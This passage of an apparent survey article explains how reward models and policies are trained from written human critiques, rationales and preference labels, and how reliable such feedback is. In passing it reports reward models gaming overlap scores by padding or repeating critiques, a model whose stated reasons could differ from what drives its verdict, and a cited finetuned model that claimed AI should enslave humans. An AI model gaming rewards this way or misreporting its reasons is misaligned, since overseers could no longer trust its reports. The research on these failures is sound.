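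The most accurate combination, recall alone with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer, was right on 46 of the 49. But when Wang and colleagues trained with recall, the reward model learned to list too many points, since extra points can't lower recall. F1 penalizes unmatched points, but in long runs the model raised its score by repeating the same critique. The researchers then had the scorer check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a zero.

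They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model with and without the bonus. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it chose the preferred answer 63.4% of the time with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper reports a higher average of 64.8% with the bonus, but that figure leaves out one of the benchmarks.) The difference was larger between policies trained with the two reward models. On a set of hard user prompts, four language-model judges preferred the policy trained with the RM-NLHF reward model in 52.3% of comparisons on average and the other policy in 39.4%, and called the rest ties. The preferred policy also wrote shorter answers, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length.

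The bonus also changed the critiques. Those from the reward model trained on labels alone contained more general praise, such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while those from the one trained with the bonus more often described answers with the words "incorrect", "unrelated" or "unusable".

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) uses a stricter rule than RM-NLHF. It multiplies the score for matching reasons by the score for the verdict, so a right verdict with no matching reason earns 0, where RM-NLHF would give it 1. The score also rises when the matching reasons come first in the model's list. Compared with label-only training, this method raised accuracy by about three percentage points on one benchmark and seven on another.

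### Extending human critiques to pairs that have none

Most preference data has no written reasons. Of the 164,062 pairs in the main RM-NLHF experiment, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 had human critiques. In a smaller test, giving the bonus on pairs with critiques and using labels alone for the rest did worse than using no critiques at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting reward signals.

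They instead trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. It takes the prompt, the two answers and the reward model's critique as input, but not the human critique. MetaRM learns from pairs with human critiques to match the reward that the overlap score gives, and its prediction replaces the bonus on the other pairs. The reward model's critiques change during training, which makes a MetaRM trained only at the start less accurate over time, so Wang and colleagues update it at every step. When they hid half of HelpSteer3's critiques and used MetaRM for those pairs, the results were comparable to training with all the critiques.

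MetaRM reduces a critique to one number, which doesn't show which point the reward model missed. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the individual points in a checklist for each pair of answers. A large language model first turns 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3 into checklists of specific claims, such as "Summary B leaves out that this is his first date." A smaller model then learns to write these checklists from the prompt and the two answers alone, so it can also write them for 48,000 pairs that have labels but no critiques.

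A verifier model compares the reward model's critique with the checklist and marks each claim as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the numbers of claims in these three groups, the score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches two claims, misses one and contradicts one scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it had missed the last claim instead of contradicting it, it would score 4/6, or 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. As in RM-NLHF, the score adds to the reward only when the verdict is right.

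EnGRICH also uses the checklist when all eight of the reward model's attempts at a pair give the wrong verdict, which leaves GRPO nothing to compare. It picks one of the failed critiques and has the reward model revise it using the marked checklist, but without seeing the label. If the revised critique reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed attempt. MulFeRL handles failed mathematics problems in much the same way.

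Li and colleagues trained two small open models with several methods and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 12,000 | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Labels only | 60,000 | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Matching reasons, as in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 12,000 | 65.86 | 66.60 |
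| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.22 | 70.32 |

EnGRICH beat label-only training by about three points with both models. RM-NLHF gained almost nothing over label-only training in this test, but a competing team ran it, with different models and less data than in the original paper. The fourth row is more encouraging for human-written reasons, since Qwen3-4B did about as well with 12,000 pairs with reasons as with 60,000 pairs with labels alone. But the smaller set came entirely from HelpSteer3, so the quality or type of its pairs may also have helped.

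In ablations with Gemma, human critiques accounted for only part of EnGRICH's gain. When Li and colleagues stopped training the checklist writer after it had learned from the human critiques, the average fell to 66.7, slightly below label-only training. When they used checklists only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the average was 67.4, about the same as with labels alone. The gain therefore depends on continuing to train the checklist writer while the reward model learns. On the 48,000 pairs without critiques, that training uses the labels to reward checklists that score critiques with right verdicts higher than critiques with wrong ones. Human critiques still mattered, because performance rose as their number increased from zero to 12,000 with the same 60,000 labeled pairs.

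The gains carried over to policy training. A policy trained with the EnGRICH reward model followed 87.1% of prompts correctly on a test of precise instructions. The policy trained with the label-only reward model scored 83.7%, slightly below its score of 84.8% before training.

### Separating the stated reason from everything else

These methods reward a model for writing the right reason, which does not guarantee that the reason determines its verdict. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method for robots that builds the reason into the reward calculation. It addresses the kind of underspecification in which a reward model can't distinguish the quality that matters from one that always accompanies it. In the main experiment, a simulated arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training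 data for each task, the larger cube is always the same colour, so a reward for choosing that colour fits the labels perfectly.

The reward model represents a robot's run as a vector φ, and a frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ. The reward is their dot product, φ · θ. The same language model turns the stated reason, "the cube is larger", into a vector ψ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a part at right angles to it:

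φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Each part has its own reward, and the two add up to the total. Suppose ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1), the preferred run is (3, 2), and the rejected one is (1, 0). The total rewards are 5 and 1. The part along the reason contributes 3 and 1, and the other part contributes 2 and 0. Ordinary preference training uses the whole gap of 4, whichever part it comes from. ReCouPLe fits the Bradley–Terry model to the first part alone, so only the gap of 2 along the reason is used to predict the preference. It also penalizes the square of the gap in the other part, which pushes that gap towards zero so that the model has to rely on size instead of colour to tell the two runs apart.

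For the test, Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours. The table shows how often the reward models still preferred the run with the larger cube after training on two tasks together, with 1,000 pairs for each:

| Training data | Picking up a cube | Placing a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reasons for 25% of pairs | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| Reasons for 50% of pairs | 76.7% | 94.7% |
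| Reasons for all pairs | 82.0% | 94.0% |

Giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs produced most of the benefit. The small differences between the last three rows are probably noise, since each figure is an average of only three runs. Adding more labels was less effective than adding reasons. On the picking task, the label-only model reached 69.3% with 2,000 pairs per task, while ReCouPLe reached 73.3% with 200.

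Hwang and colleagues also tested a method that kept the ordinary preference loss and added a second loss for scoring runs by the stated reason. It scored 62.0% and 80.0%, about the same as labels alone, because the model could still use colour.

ReCouPLe's advantage was smaller when it was trained on four tasks. The larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two, so a model could learn from the labels alone that colour didn't matter. ReCouPLe then did better on picking and placing, tied on pushing and did worse on pulling. This supports the view that varied pairs can partly replace written reasons.

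These are nearly ideal conditions for ReCouPLe. A program supplied the reasons, every reason was true, and in the cube tasks a single quality explained every preference. Because people often have several reasons and mention only one, Hwang and colleagues also offer a looser version, which requires only that the part along the reason contribute more to the preference than the other part. The looser version hardly helped on the two cube tasks, but it did better than the strict version in another simulated test, which had four or five possible reasons per task and a misleading background colour.

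### Reasons that a model writes for itself

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, avoid collecting human reasons altogether. They gave a language model a prompt, two answers and the label, and asked it to explain the preference. They then added the explanation to DPO:

loss = DPO loss − γ log π(rationale | prompt, preferred answer, rejected answer)

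The second term, weighted by γ, trains the policy to write the rationale given the pair and the label. Users never see these rationales, so any benefit to ordinary answers has to come through the shared parameters, as in RLTF-FM, which trains a model to predict critiques of its answers.

In the main experiments, Mistral 7B Instruct both wrote the rationales and learned from them. With GPT-4o as the judge, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to reach a win rate of 60% against the model before preference training. With rationales, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66%. On one dataset, the model trained with rationales beat the DPO model with answers less than a fifth as long. It was also slightly more accurate on trivia questions.

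The result is surprising because these rationales contain no new information about the judges. The model that wrote them saw only the pair and the label, so it would have had to guess whether a judge preferred an answer for its accuracy or its length. The rationales may help by steering training towards qualities the model already associates with good answers. Many mentioned general qualities such as clarity and conciseness, and these led to faster learning than detailed rationales did. If the judges had cared about something unusual, the same process could have taught the model a conventional reason instead of the judges' actual one.

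The content of the rationales mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled them so that each explained a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the originals. A model trained on rationales with reversed meanings won 10%. But training a model to write irrelevant or false text could itself damage its answers, so neither result shows that correct rationales taught the model why people chose as they did.

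### Does agreement with a person show sound judgment?

RM-NLHF and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* treat a critique as better the more it agrees with a human one, and EnGRICH's checklists start from the same idea. Comparing a model's critique with a human one can expose bad reasoning. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a user asks for advertisements for "Tips" with a limit of 100. Human experts preferred the second answer because the first never named the product, used hashtags and was too long, though they noted that the second omitted a required idea. OpenAI's o3 found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer but found none of them. It praised the emojis and accepted the answer's heading, "Under 100 Characters", without counting.

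Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a person rarely lists every good reason. When limited to a fixed number of reasons, such as five, even the best models in that paper recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. The paper doesn't report how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would recover, so it's unclear how far below human performance this is. For a separate creative-writing test, three annotators judged each of 350 examples, and the researchers discarded those on which the annotators disagreed, leaving only 207. A reward model that gives a minority view on one of the 143 discarded examples isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

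The measured rate of flawed critiques also depends heavily on the source of the reference and the model that compares critiques with it. In the RM-NLHF paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 26.1% on HelpSteer3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer. Lai and colleagues measured 12.4% for the same model and dataset, using Gemini 3 Pro to merge several people's comments into one reference and judge the critiques against it. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of the models they tested, 5.6%, which may partly reflect agreement with its own wording and priorities. For datasets without human comments, it wrote the reference from the label alone, so those results measure agreement with Gemini rather than with people.

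A critique can also match a person's without being the basis for the verdict. A reward model could learn to write that A is more accurate while still choosing A for its length, and it would earn the full bonus whenever the more accurate answer was also the longer one. ReCouPLe's colour swap tests for this kind of shortcut directly. The closest equivalent for text is RM-Bench, which presents each good and bad answer in three styles and checks whether the reward model still chooses the better content. EnGRICH beat label-only training there by 1.3 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.1 with Gemma. The gain was its smallest across the seven benchmarks with Qwen3-4B and its second smallest with Gemma. So learning to give better reasons seems to have reduced the reliance on style only a little.

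Using the critiques to correct answers gives stronger evidence that the critiques themselves improved. Wang and colleagues gave critiques from two reward models to an editor model, told it to change only what the critique mentioned, and tested the resulting programs. Of the 164 programs, 82.3% passed with critiques from the label-only reward model and 87.2%, or eight more programs, passed with critiques from RM-NLHF. The test didn't use human critiques, so the model learning to sound like an annotator can't explain the improvement.

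## Does language feedback make it easier to see what a model was taught?

Luo and colleagues object to scalar rewards partly because they are hard to interpret. One critique might call an answer redundant but correct and another might call it compact but full of typos, and both could become a reward of 0.8. Anyone who reads the critiques can tell the two answers apart, which is impossible from the rewards. But "interpretable" can mean at least three things here:

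- **Readable data:** a person can see what the judges asked for.
- **Readable updates:** a person can see what a piece of feedback changes in the model's output.
- **An explainable model:** a person can say why the trained model behaves as it does and predict what it will do with new prompts.

Language feedback has a clear advantage only in the readability of the data, and even there preference labels reveal more than one might expect.

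### What an auditor can do with critiques

The simplest way to audit language feedback is to count the critiques by topic. Of the 5,000 critiques that Scheurer and colleagues collected for ILF, 77% concerned missing information, 16% factual accuracy, 5% coherence and 2% something else. From these counts, an auditor could infer before any training that the data mainly teach a model to include more information, and that only about 800 examples correct a factual error.

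An auditor can also look for contradictions, such as critiques that ask for more detail in some summaries and less in similar ones. If an instruction turns out to be harmful, developers can delete the critiques that contain it, much as Luo and colleagues removed the comments on length that had destabilized their training.

Both audits are harder with preference labels alone. An auditor can count how often the longer summary won, but the count doesn't show whether length was the reason. If a long summary wins one comparison and a short one wins the next, the judges may have disagreed about length or judged by something else.

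Two public preference datasets also contain written feedback, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). Users sometimes commented on whole conversations in PRISM and on individual choices in Community Alignment.

### Recovering reasons from labels

Researchers have also tried to work out the reasons afterwards. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turn Constitutional AI around. Instead of using written principles to choose between answers, they search for a short list of principles that reproduces choices people have already made. Their algorithm has five steps:

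1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply.
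5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the others by right choices minus wrong ones.

A principle that applies to 300 pairs and picks the preferred answer in 210 of them would score 120.

To test a list of principles, Findeis and colleagues put it in a language model's prompt and had the model label new pairs. GPT-4o already agreed with most human labels without any principles, so they also reversed every label and repeated the test. From 65 reversed labels, the algorithm found principles that let GPT-4o reproduce 66% of the unseen ones, compared with 27% without principles. With 324 training pairs, the figures were 61% and 34%. The principles therefore contained information about the labels, but left about a third of them unexplained.

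The group then used the method to look for biases in three public datasets. The table shows how often each principle matched people's preferences, with the share of pairs it applied to in brackets. A figure below 50% means people tended to prefer the answer that went against the principle.

| "Choose the answer that..." | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 52.2% (80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
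| has a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| puts neutrality before information | too few pairs | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public comparing chatbots, while PRISM recruited a diverse group of people and encouraged them to discuss values and controversial subjects. That may be why the two datasets differ on neutrality. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found a similar pattern for politeness. Labels in PRISM and the MultiPref dataset favoured more polite answers, but labels in general arena data hardly did.

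Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the differences between the answers. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four of them for each pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, and another model checks the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, the researchers fit this formula for each feature:

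P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the amount of the feature in answer A minus the amount in answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. The sign of β shows whether people favoured the feature when the answers were equally long.

The features don't depend on the labels, so the method can show in advance which preferences a dataset can measure. In PRISM, the answers often differed in whether they engaged with a sensitive question. In Community Alignment, they differed more in content, such as whether they recommended practical steps or a change of attitude.

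Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They measured prediction by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672 and a finetuned reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. That share varied widely across datasets, from 93% on Arena to only 30% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

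They also compared the features with the reasons annotators wrote for 5,000 choices in Community Alignment. At least one of the four active features matched the written reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The 33.3% baseline suggests that the matching was fairly lenient. In one match, an annotator chose a cycling itinerary because its list format was easier to follow. In one mismatch, the strongest feature was an impersonal tone, but the annotator had liked a clear statement about which operating system a design program runs on.

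On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer often contained unsafe material. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. The new model scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, where random guessing would score 25%. Its other scores hardly changed. Preference labels without written reasons were therefore enough to find a harmful lesson in the data, trace it to particular examples and reduce its effect.

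However, both methods find correlations, and several lists of principles may fit the same labels equally well. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Without reading them, someone could easily conclude that the annotators didn't care about the environment, even though 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A judge could have prevented this misunderstanding by writing "I didn't ask about this".

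A compromise is to infer a reason from the choice and ask the person whether it is right. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried this in *From Weights to Words*, using moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people in each experiment. After each choice, participants saw statements about what they seemed to like or dislike, and could correct them. These corrections improved predictions of their other choices. The method may be harder to use for chatbots, because the qualities it named accounted for 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for language models' answers.

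### Watching an update token by token

Self-distillation can show how a model interprets feedback. SDPO, described earlier, compares the probability of each token in an answer with and without the user's reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues drew the result as a heatmap for 24 conversations with Qwen3-8B, with blue for tokens that training would reinforce and red for those it would discourage.

In one conversation, the user asked for a more formal version of an email. The picture shows the words "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" in deep red, although the user had not singled them out. The same picture for DPO would show two blocks of solid colour, because DPO applies one weight to every token of the preferred answer and the opposite weight to every token of the rejected one.

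The heatmaps for irrelevant replies, such as the multiplication question mentioned earlier, were nearly blank, so the colours in the other examples depended on what the user wrote, not merely on whether they sent another message. Faint blue patches occasionally appeared, mostly on tokens the model had been unsure about. The model apparently treats a change of subject as neutral or as mild approval, which could be a mistake when a user has given up.

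An auditor can use the heatmaps to compare what the model took from the reply with what the user probably meant, but not to tell how widely the model will apply it. The user may have wanted a formal tone for this email only, and the same words would be red whether training made the model more formal in work emails or in everything it wrote. The paper also gives these examples only as illustrations and doesn't test whether people can use them to predict the trained model's behaviour.

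ILF shows less precisely what each update teaches. An auditor can compare the first summary with the refinement, but the policy learns from the whole refinement, including changes that nobody requested. In testing, about two in five of the selected refinements missed the critique's main point, so an auditor who read only the critiques would often be wrong about what an example taught.

### What the trained model learned

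Even a refinement that follows its critique perfectly can teach the policy things the critique didn't ask for. Suppose a refiner adds the first date to the beach summary and also changes a plain opening into a cheerful one. If it makes the openings of thousands of summaries cheerful, the policy will learn to be cheerful, though no critique will mention it.

Scheurer and colleagues measured how far finetuning moved GPT-3, using KL divergence in both directions. They were interested because earlier research had found that models trained on preference labels were more likely to pick up undesirable behaviour the further they moved from their starting point. These are the results in nats, the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms:

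| GPT-3 finetuned on | Measured on the finetuned model's text | Measured on the original GPT-3's text |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements (ILF) | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Initial summaries | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Human summaries | 0.55 | 0.12 |

(The paper's discussion puts human summaries second, but its own figures put them last.)

The researchers had expected finetuning on refinements to change the model less than finetuning on human summaries, because GPT-3 already assigned the refinements higher probability. It instead changed the model more, and they suggest that this may partly explain why people preferred the ILF model's summaries. The critiques can't fully explain the change, since finetuning on initial summaries, which involved no critiques, also changed the model more than human summaries did. The same OpenAI model wrote both the initial summaries and the refinements, so GPT-3 may have learned that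 model's general tendencies.

These figures are limited evidence about interpretability. KL divergence measures how much a model changed but not what changed. The researchers also had the models write freely, without a Reddit post in the prompt, so the figures don't show how much their summaries changed. The table compares ILF only with other kinds of imitation, so it doesn't show whether ILF changes a model more than preference training does.

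Luo and colleagues provide a clearer example of a policy learning something its feedback didn't state. Their feedback-conditional policy included code in 22.7% of its answers to mathematics problems when the prompt contained a favourable comment, and in 55.6% when it contained a harsh comment that called the answer incoherent and disorganized. The answers were also more than twice as long with the harsh comment, which didn't mention code or length. Presumably, harsh comments in the training data were attached to long answers with code, and the policy learned the association.

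Readable training data can also have effects that few readers would predict. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite work on emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned to write insecure code behaved maliciously in unrelated conversations, including by asserting that AI should enslave humans. The training examples were programs rather than critiques, but anyone could have read them before training.

Explaining the trained model therefore requires tools that examine the model itself, whichever kind of feedback it learned from. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains probes, small models that read another model's internal activity, to estimate the feedback patterns the finetuned model has learned. It then compares these estimates with the feedback the model actually received. Such tools can find patterns that aren't there, so *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting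 Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) adds safeguards. It compares what a reward model has learned about users with eleven named concepts, and checks each match against 10,000 random directions. It also repeats the comparison after removing the component along the original reward model's scoring direction, to isolate what the users' data added.

### The case for and against

The best argument for calling language feedback more interpretable is that it explains individual judgements, while methods that work from labels mostly recover general tendencies. Annotators in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Methods that work from labels can also miss rare reasons. By default, Inverse Constitutional AI drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs, so it could miss a dangerous medical error that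 appears in one answer out of a thousand, which a single critique could point out. The critique also comes from the judge, whereas a recovered principle is a language model's guess at the judge's reasons.

The main objection is that critiques may give an auditor too much confidence. People can be wrong about their own reasons, and a reward model can reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. Even sincere statements may be hard to connect to the text of an answer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the reasons PRISM users gave matched the qualities they perceived in the answers, but their general priorities were, on average, almost unrelated to measurable stand-ins for those qualities in the text. Requests about length were an exception.

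Preference training also produces a reward model, which developers can audit before the policy changes. They can check whether it favours longer or more flattering versions of an answer, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. ILF has only a selector that checks whether a refinement follows its critique, which reveals little about what the policy will learn from the rest of the text.

In a fair test, one group of auditors would get the critiques and another would get the labels, along with the best tools for analysing them. Both groups would predict how the trained models behave on new prompts, and the researchers would check the predictions. The relabelling experiment on Arena came close to this for labels, although it tested a reward model rather than a policy.

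## Why is reliable written feedback hard to get from people?

The methods in earlier sections work only if the feedback is good, and a good critique is harder to get from people than a choice between two answers. Annotators who read the same answer comment on different things. They may not know why they preferred one answer to another, they rarely say how widely a comment applies, and they miss errors outside their expertise. Each problem has a partial remedy, but one remedy makes another problem worse.

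### Annotators write about different things

Scheurer and colleagues hired 31 annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI to write the 5,000 critiques for the main ILF experiment. For each Reddit post, an annotator chose the better of two summaries and then described the most important shortcoming of a third, which they could praise instead if they found nothing wrong with it. The annotator also marked whether the critique concerned coverage, accuracy, coherence or something else, and wrote an ideal summary. Critiques had to be short and make sense to someone who hadn't read the category definitions, but annotators could otherwise write what they liked. The critiques averaged about 20 tokens, and annotators reported that 92% of them left out no important shortcoming.

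To check the quality of the work, 17 annotators labelled the same ten posts. They agreed with the researchers on which summary was better 81% of the time, and with one another 70% of the time. These figures cover only the choice between two summaries, and the paper doesn't report how often two annotators would name the same shortcoming.

In the 2022 pilot, two of the researchers wrote the 100 critiques themselves, following instructions to explain how to improve each summary. One summary was about whether a woman should ask "her committed boyfriend" if he had lied about visiting an old flame. The researcher who critiqued it suggested removing "committed" and adding that the visit would have been early in the relationship, that the boyfriend had already denied it when they were both drunk, and that he had lied before. The critique contained almost everything a refiner needed to write the new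 summary.

Scheurer and colleagues used this resemblance to select refinements in the pilot. They embedded the critique and 20 refinements, then kept the refinement most similar to the critique. The selected refinements beat the original summaries 67.0% of the time, compared with 60.5% for refinements chosen at random. With the crowd-written critiques of 2023, refinements selected the same way beat randomly chosen ones only 48.3% of the time (standard error three points), which is no better than chance.

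The beach example shows why the wording of feedback matters. "It should mention that this is his first ever date" has a lot in common with a summary that mentions the date. "It doesn't explain why he needs advice" is a fair complaint about the same omission but is much less similar to a good refinement.

Scheurer and colleagues think the method failed because many annotators write more varied critiques than two researchers do. That is plausible, but the instructions and the number of refinements to choose from had also changed. The pilot's success is also uncertain, since the gain from 60.5% to 67.0% is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two results as independent.

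They addressed this with the selector described earlier, a language model that checks whether a refinement incorporates the critique, so the refinement doesn't have to resemble the critique. The selector is sensitive to how its question is phrased. With a single wording, its choices beat random ones in 50% to 58% of comparisons. Developers could also return to the pilot's instructions and ask every annotator for a specific improvement, but an annotator who noticed a fault without knowing how to fix it would then have nothing to write.

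### Collecting several critiques and removing outliers

Nvidia's HelpSteer3, the source of the human critiques for several reward models described earlier, relies on numbers instead. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, describe a procedure that involved more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries:

1. Three to five annotators each write 50 to 250 words about an answer. They have to begin with "The response is", followed by a rating from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful".
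2. The researchers keep the three critiques whose ratings are closest to one another.
3. They drop the answer altogether if even those three ratings are far apart, such as "slightly helpful" and "perfectly helpful".

The guidelines also ban vague statements, lists and sentences that begin with "I think". The researchers remove outliers because, in the early critiques they read, an annotator who disagreed with all the others was usually wrong.

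High agreement between annotators takes a lot of filtering. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the series, reports low agreement at first. The vendor then reviewed every annotation at least twice and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Agreement on helpfulness rose to a weighted kappa of 0.706, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On this measure, a disagreement twice as large counts four times as much. About half of the annotations were left out of the final dataset.

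Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for the pairwise judgements that accompany the HelpSteer3 critiques in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. This figure is partly a result of filtering the annotators' scores. Annotators judge each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If five of them give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3, the filter keeps the last three and the dataset records a clear preference for the second answer. The scores of the two annotators who preferred the first answer no longer count towards the measured disagreement.

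Neither kappa measures whether the critiques agree, and people can give the same rating for unrelated reasons. In one HelpSteer3 example, the prompt was just "Tourism marriage" and the answer explained destination weddings. Two annotators rated it mostly helpful, but one praised it for making sense of an unclear prompt while the other complained about generic points, such as the claim that a wedding abroad offers "unique experiences". A third rated it perfectly helpful. The researchers consider this variety useful because different people notice different faults.

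The researchers had more trouble with the editors, a separate group of annotators who had to revise the answers according to the critiques. Early in the project, many editors instead made the changes they personally thought necessary. One editor of the wedding answer removed the point about unique experiences, as the critic had asked, but also deleted a point about the local economy and added a paragraph about legal paperwork. The researchers inspected a sample of these disagreements and found that the critics were right much more often than the editors. Their explanation is that an editor who admits to a serious fault has to do a lot of rewriting, while a critic only has to point it out. Edits that ignored the critiques shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed them added about 33.

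### Do people know their own reasons?

A critique can be clear and well written without describing what influenced the judge. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment, reported in 1977 by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described differences between the identical pairs.

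In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose between two faces, secretly switched the chosen face for the other, and asked them why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Many gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, where people presumably had firmer opinions, they noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

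Wu repeated the test with the kind of work that produces preference data. Fifty people on the crowdwork platform Prolific each read 20 prompts from Anthropic's public preference dataset and chose the better of two chatbot answers to each. After half of the choices, they had to justify their decision on a page that showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

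Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. Their justifications for the switched answers were about as long as their other justifications and took about as much time to write. For a prompt asking why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer that described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

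The 91% overstates how often people were fooled. An objection counted only if the participant wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had chosen. Nine people who never objected described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards, and some justifications matched the original answer better than the displayed one. Switches were also easy to miss because the answers were short and the justification page hid the alternative. The participants probably had weak preferences too, since their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how often specialists would notice a switch in long answers in their own field with both versions in view.

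The experiment is more direct evidence against written rationales than against preference labels, because the switch happened after the participant had chosen. The label would still have recorded the original choice, and only the written reason concerned the wrong answer. Wu interprets the result as a problem for labels, arguing that people partly construct their preferences while answering. The low agreement with existing labels also suggests that many of those were unreliable.

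How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the text. "A is better because it mentions the first date" claims both that summary A mentions the date, which anyone can check, and that the judge chose A for that reason. The psychological experiments mainly cast doubt on the second kind of claim, but ILF needs only the first. If summary B omits the date, a refiner can add it, whatever made the judge dislike B. Mistaken reasons matter more for a reward model that learns from rationales. If judges choose answers for their length but sincerely believe they chose them for accuracy, the model will learn to value accuracy and will predict the judges' choices less well. That may still be an improvement, since the judges would probably want to reward accuracy if they thought about it.

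Wu suggests, among other remedies, that annotators commit to explicit criteria before they choose. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* partly implement this. Annotators must keep their choice consistent with how helpful each answer is, then prioritize correctness, followed by clarity. They may use length to decide only if everything else is equal.

Such rules make judgements more consistent, but they also influence the reasons people give. Wang, Zeng and colleagues counted keywords in the rationales and found words related to correctness in 49.4% and words related to length or detail in 31.2%. The second figure was 38.0% for programming prompts, probably because the guidelines told those annotators to check whether the code had enough comments. The length allowed for a rationale also affects which reasons appear. HelpSteer3 limits a rationale to one or two sentences. HelpSteer2 had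 no such limit, and its rationales were more than twice as long, with 67.7% mentioning correctness. The prompts also differed, which could explain some of the gap, but a reason left out of a short rationale may still have influenced the annotator's choice.

### How widely does a comment apply?

Even a true comment can leave out necessary information. "Too long" doesn't give a target length. If a user asks for a lasagne recipe and then replies "make it vegan", the user may be vegan or may have a vegan guest coming to dinner. The model should apply the request to future recipes in the first case, but only to this meal in the second.

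In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied how to train a model on a single sentence of this kind, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". They found that existing methods overgeneralize. The more closely a trained model followed the feedback where it applied, the more its answers also changed where it didn't. This is another case of underspecification, because if all the training examples are emails to the boss, avoiding emojis in those emails and avoiding them everywhere fit the data equally well.

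Their remedy, called C3PO, has GPT-4 write examples that show where the feedback applies and where it stops. One piece of feedback asked for code without any explanation in reply to specific Python questions. The table shows how C3PO used it:

| Type of prompt | Example | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Prefer an answer with code alone to the original answer |
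| Near scope | "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" | Keep the original answer |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Keep the original answer |

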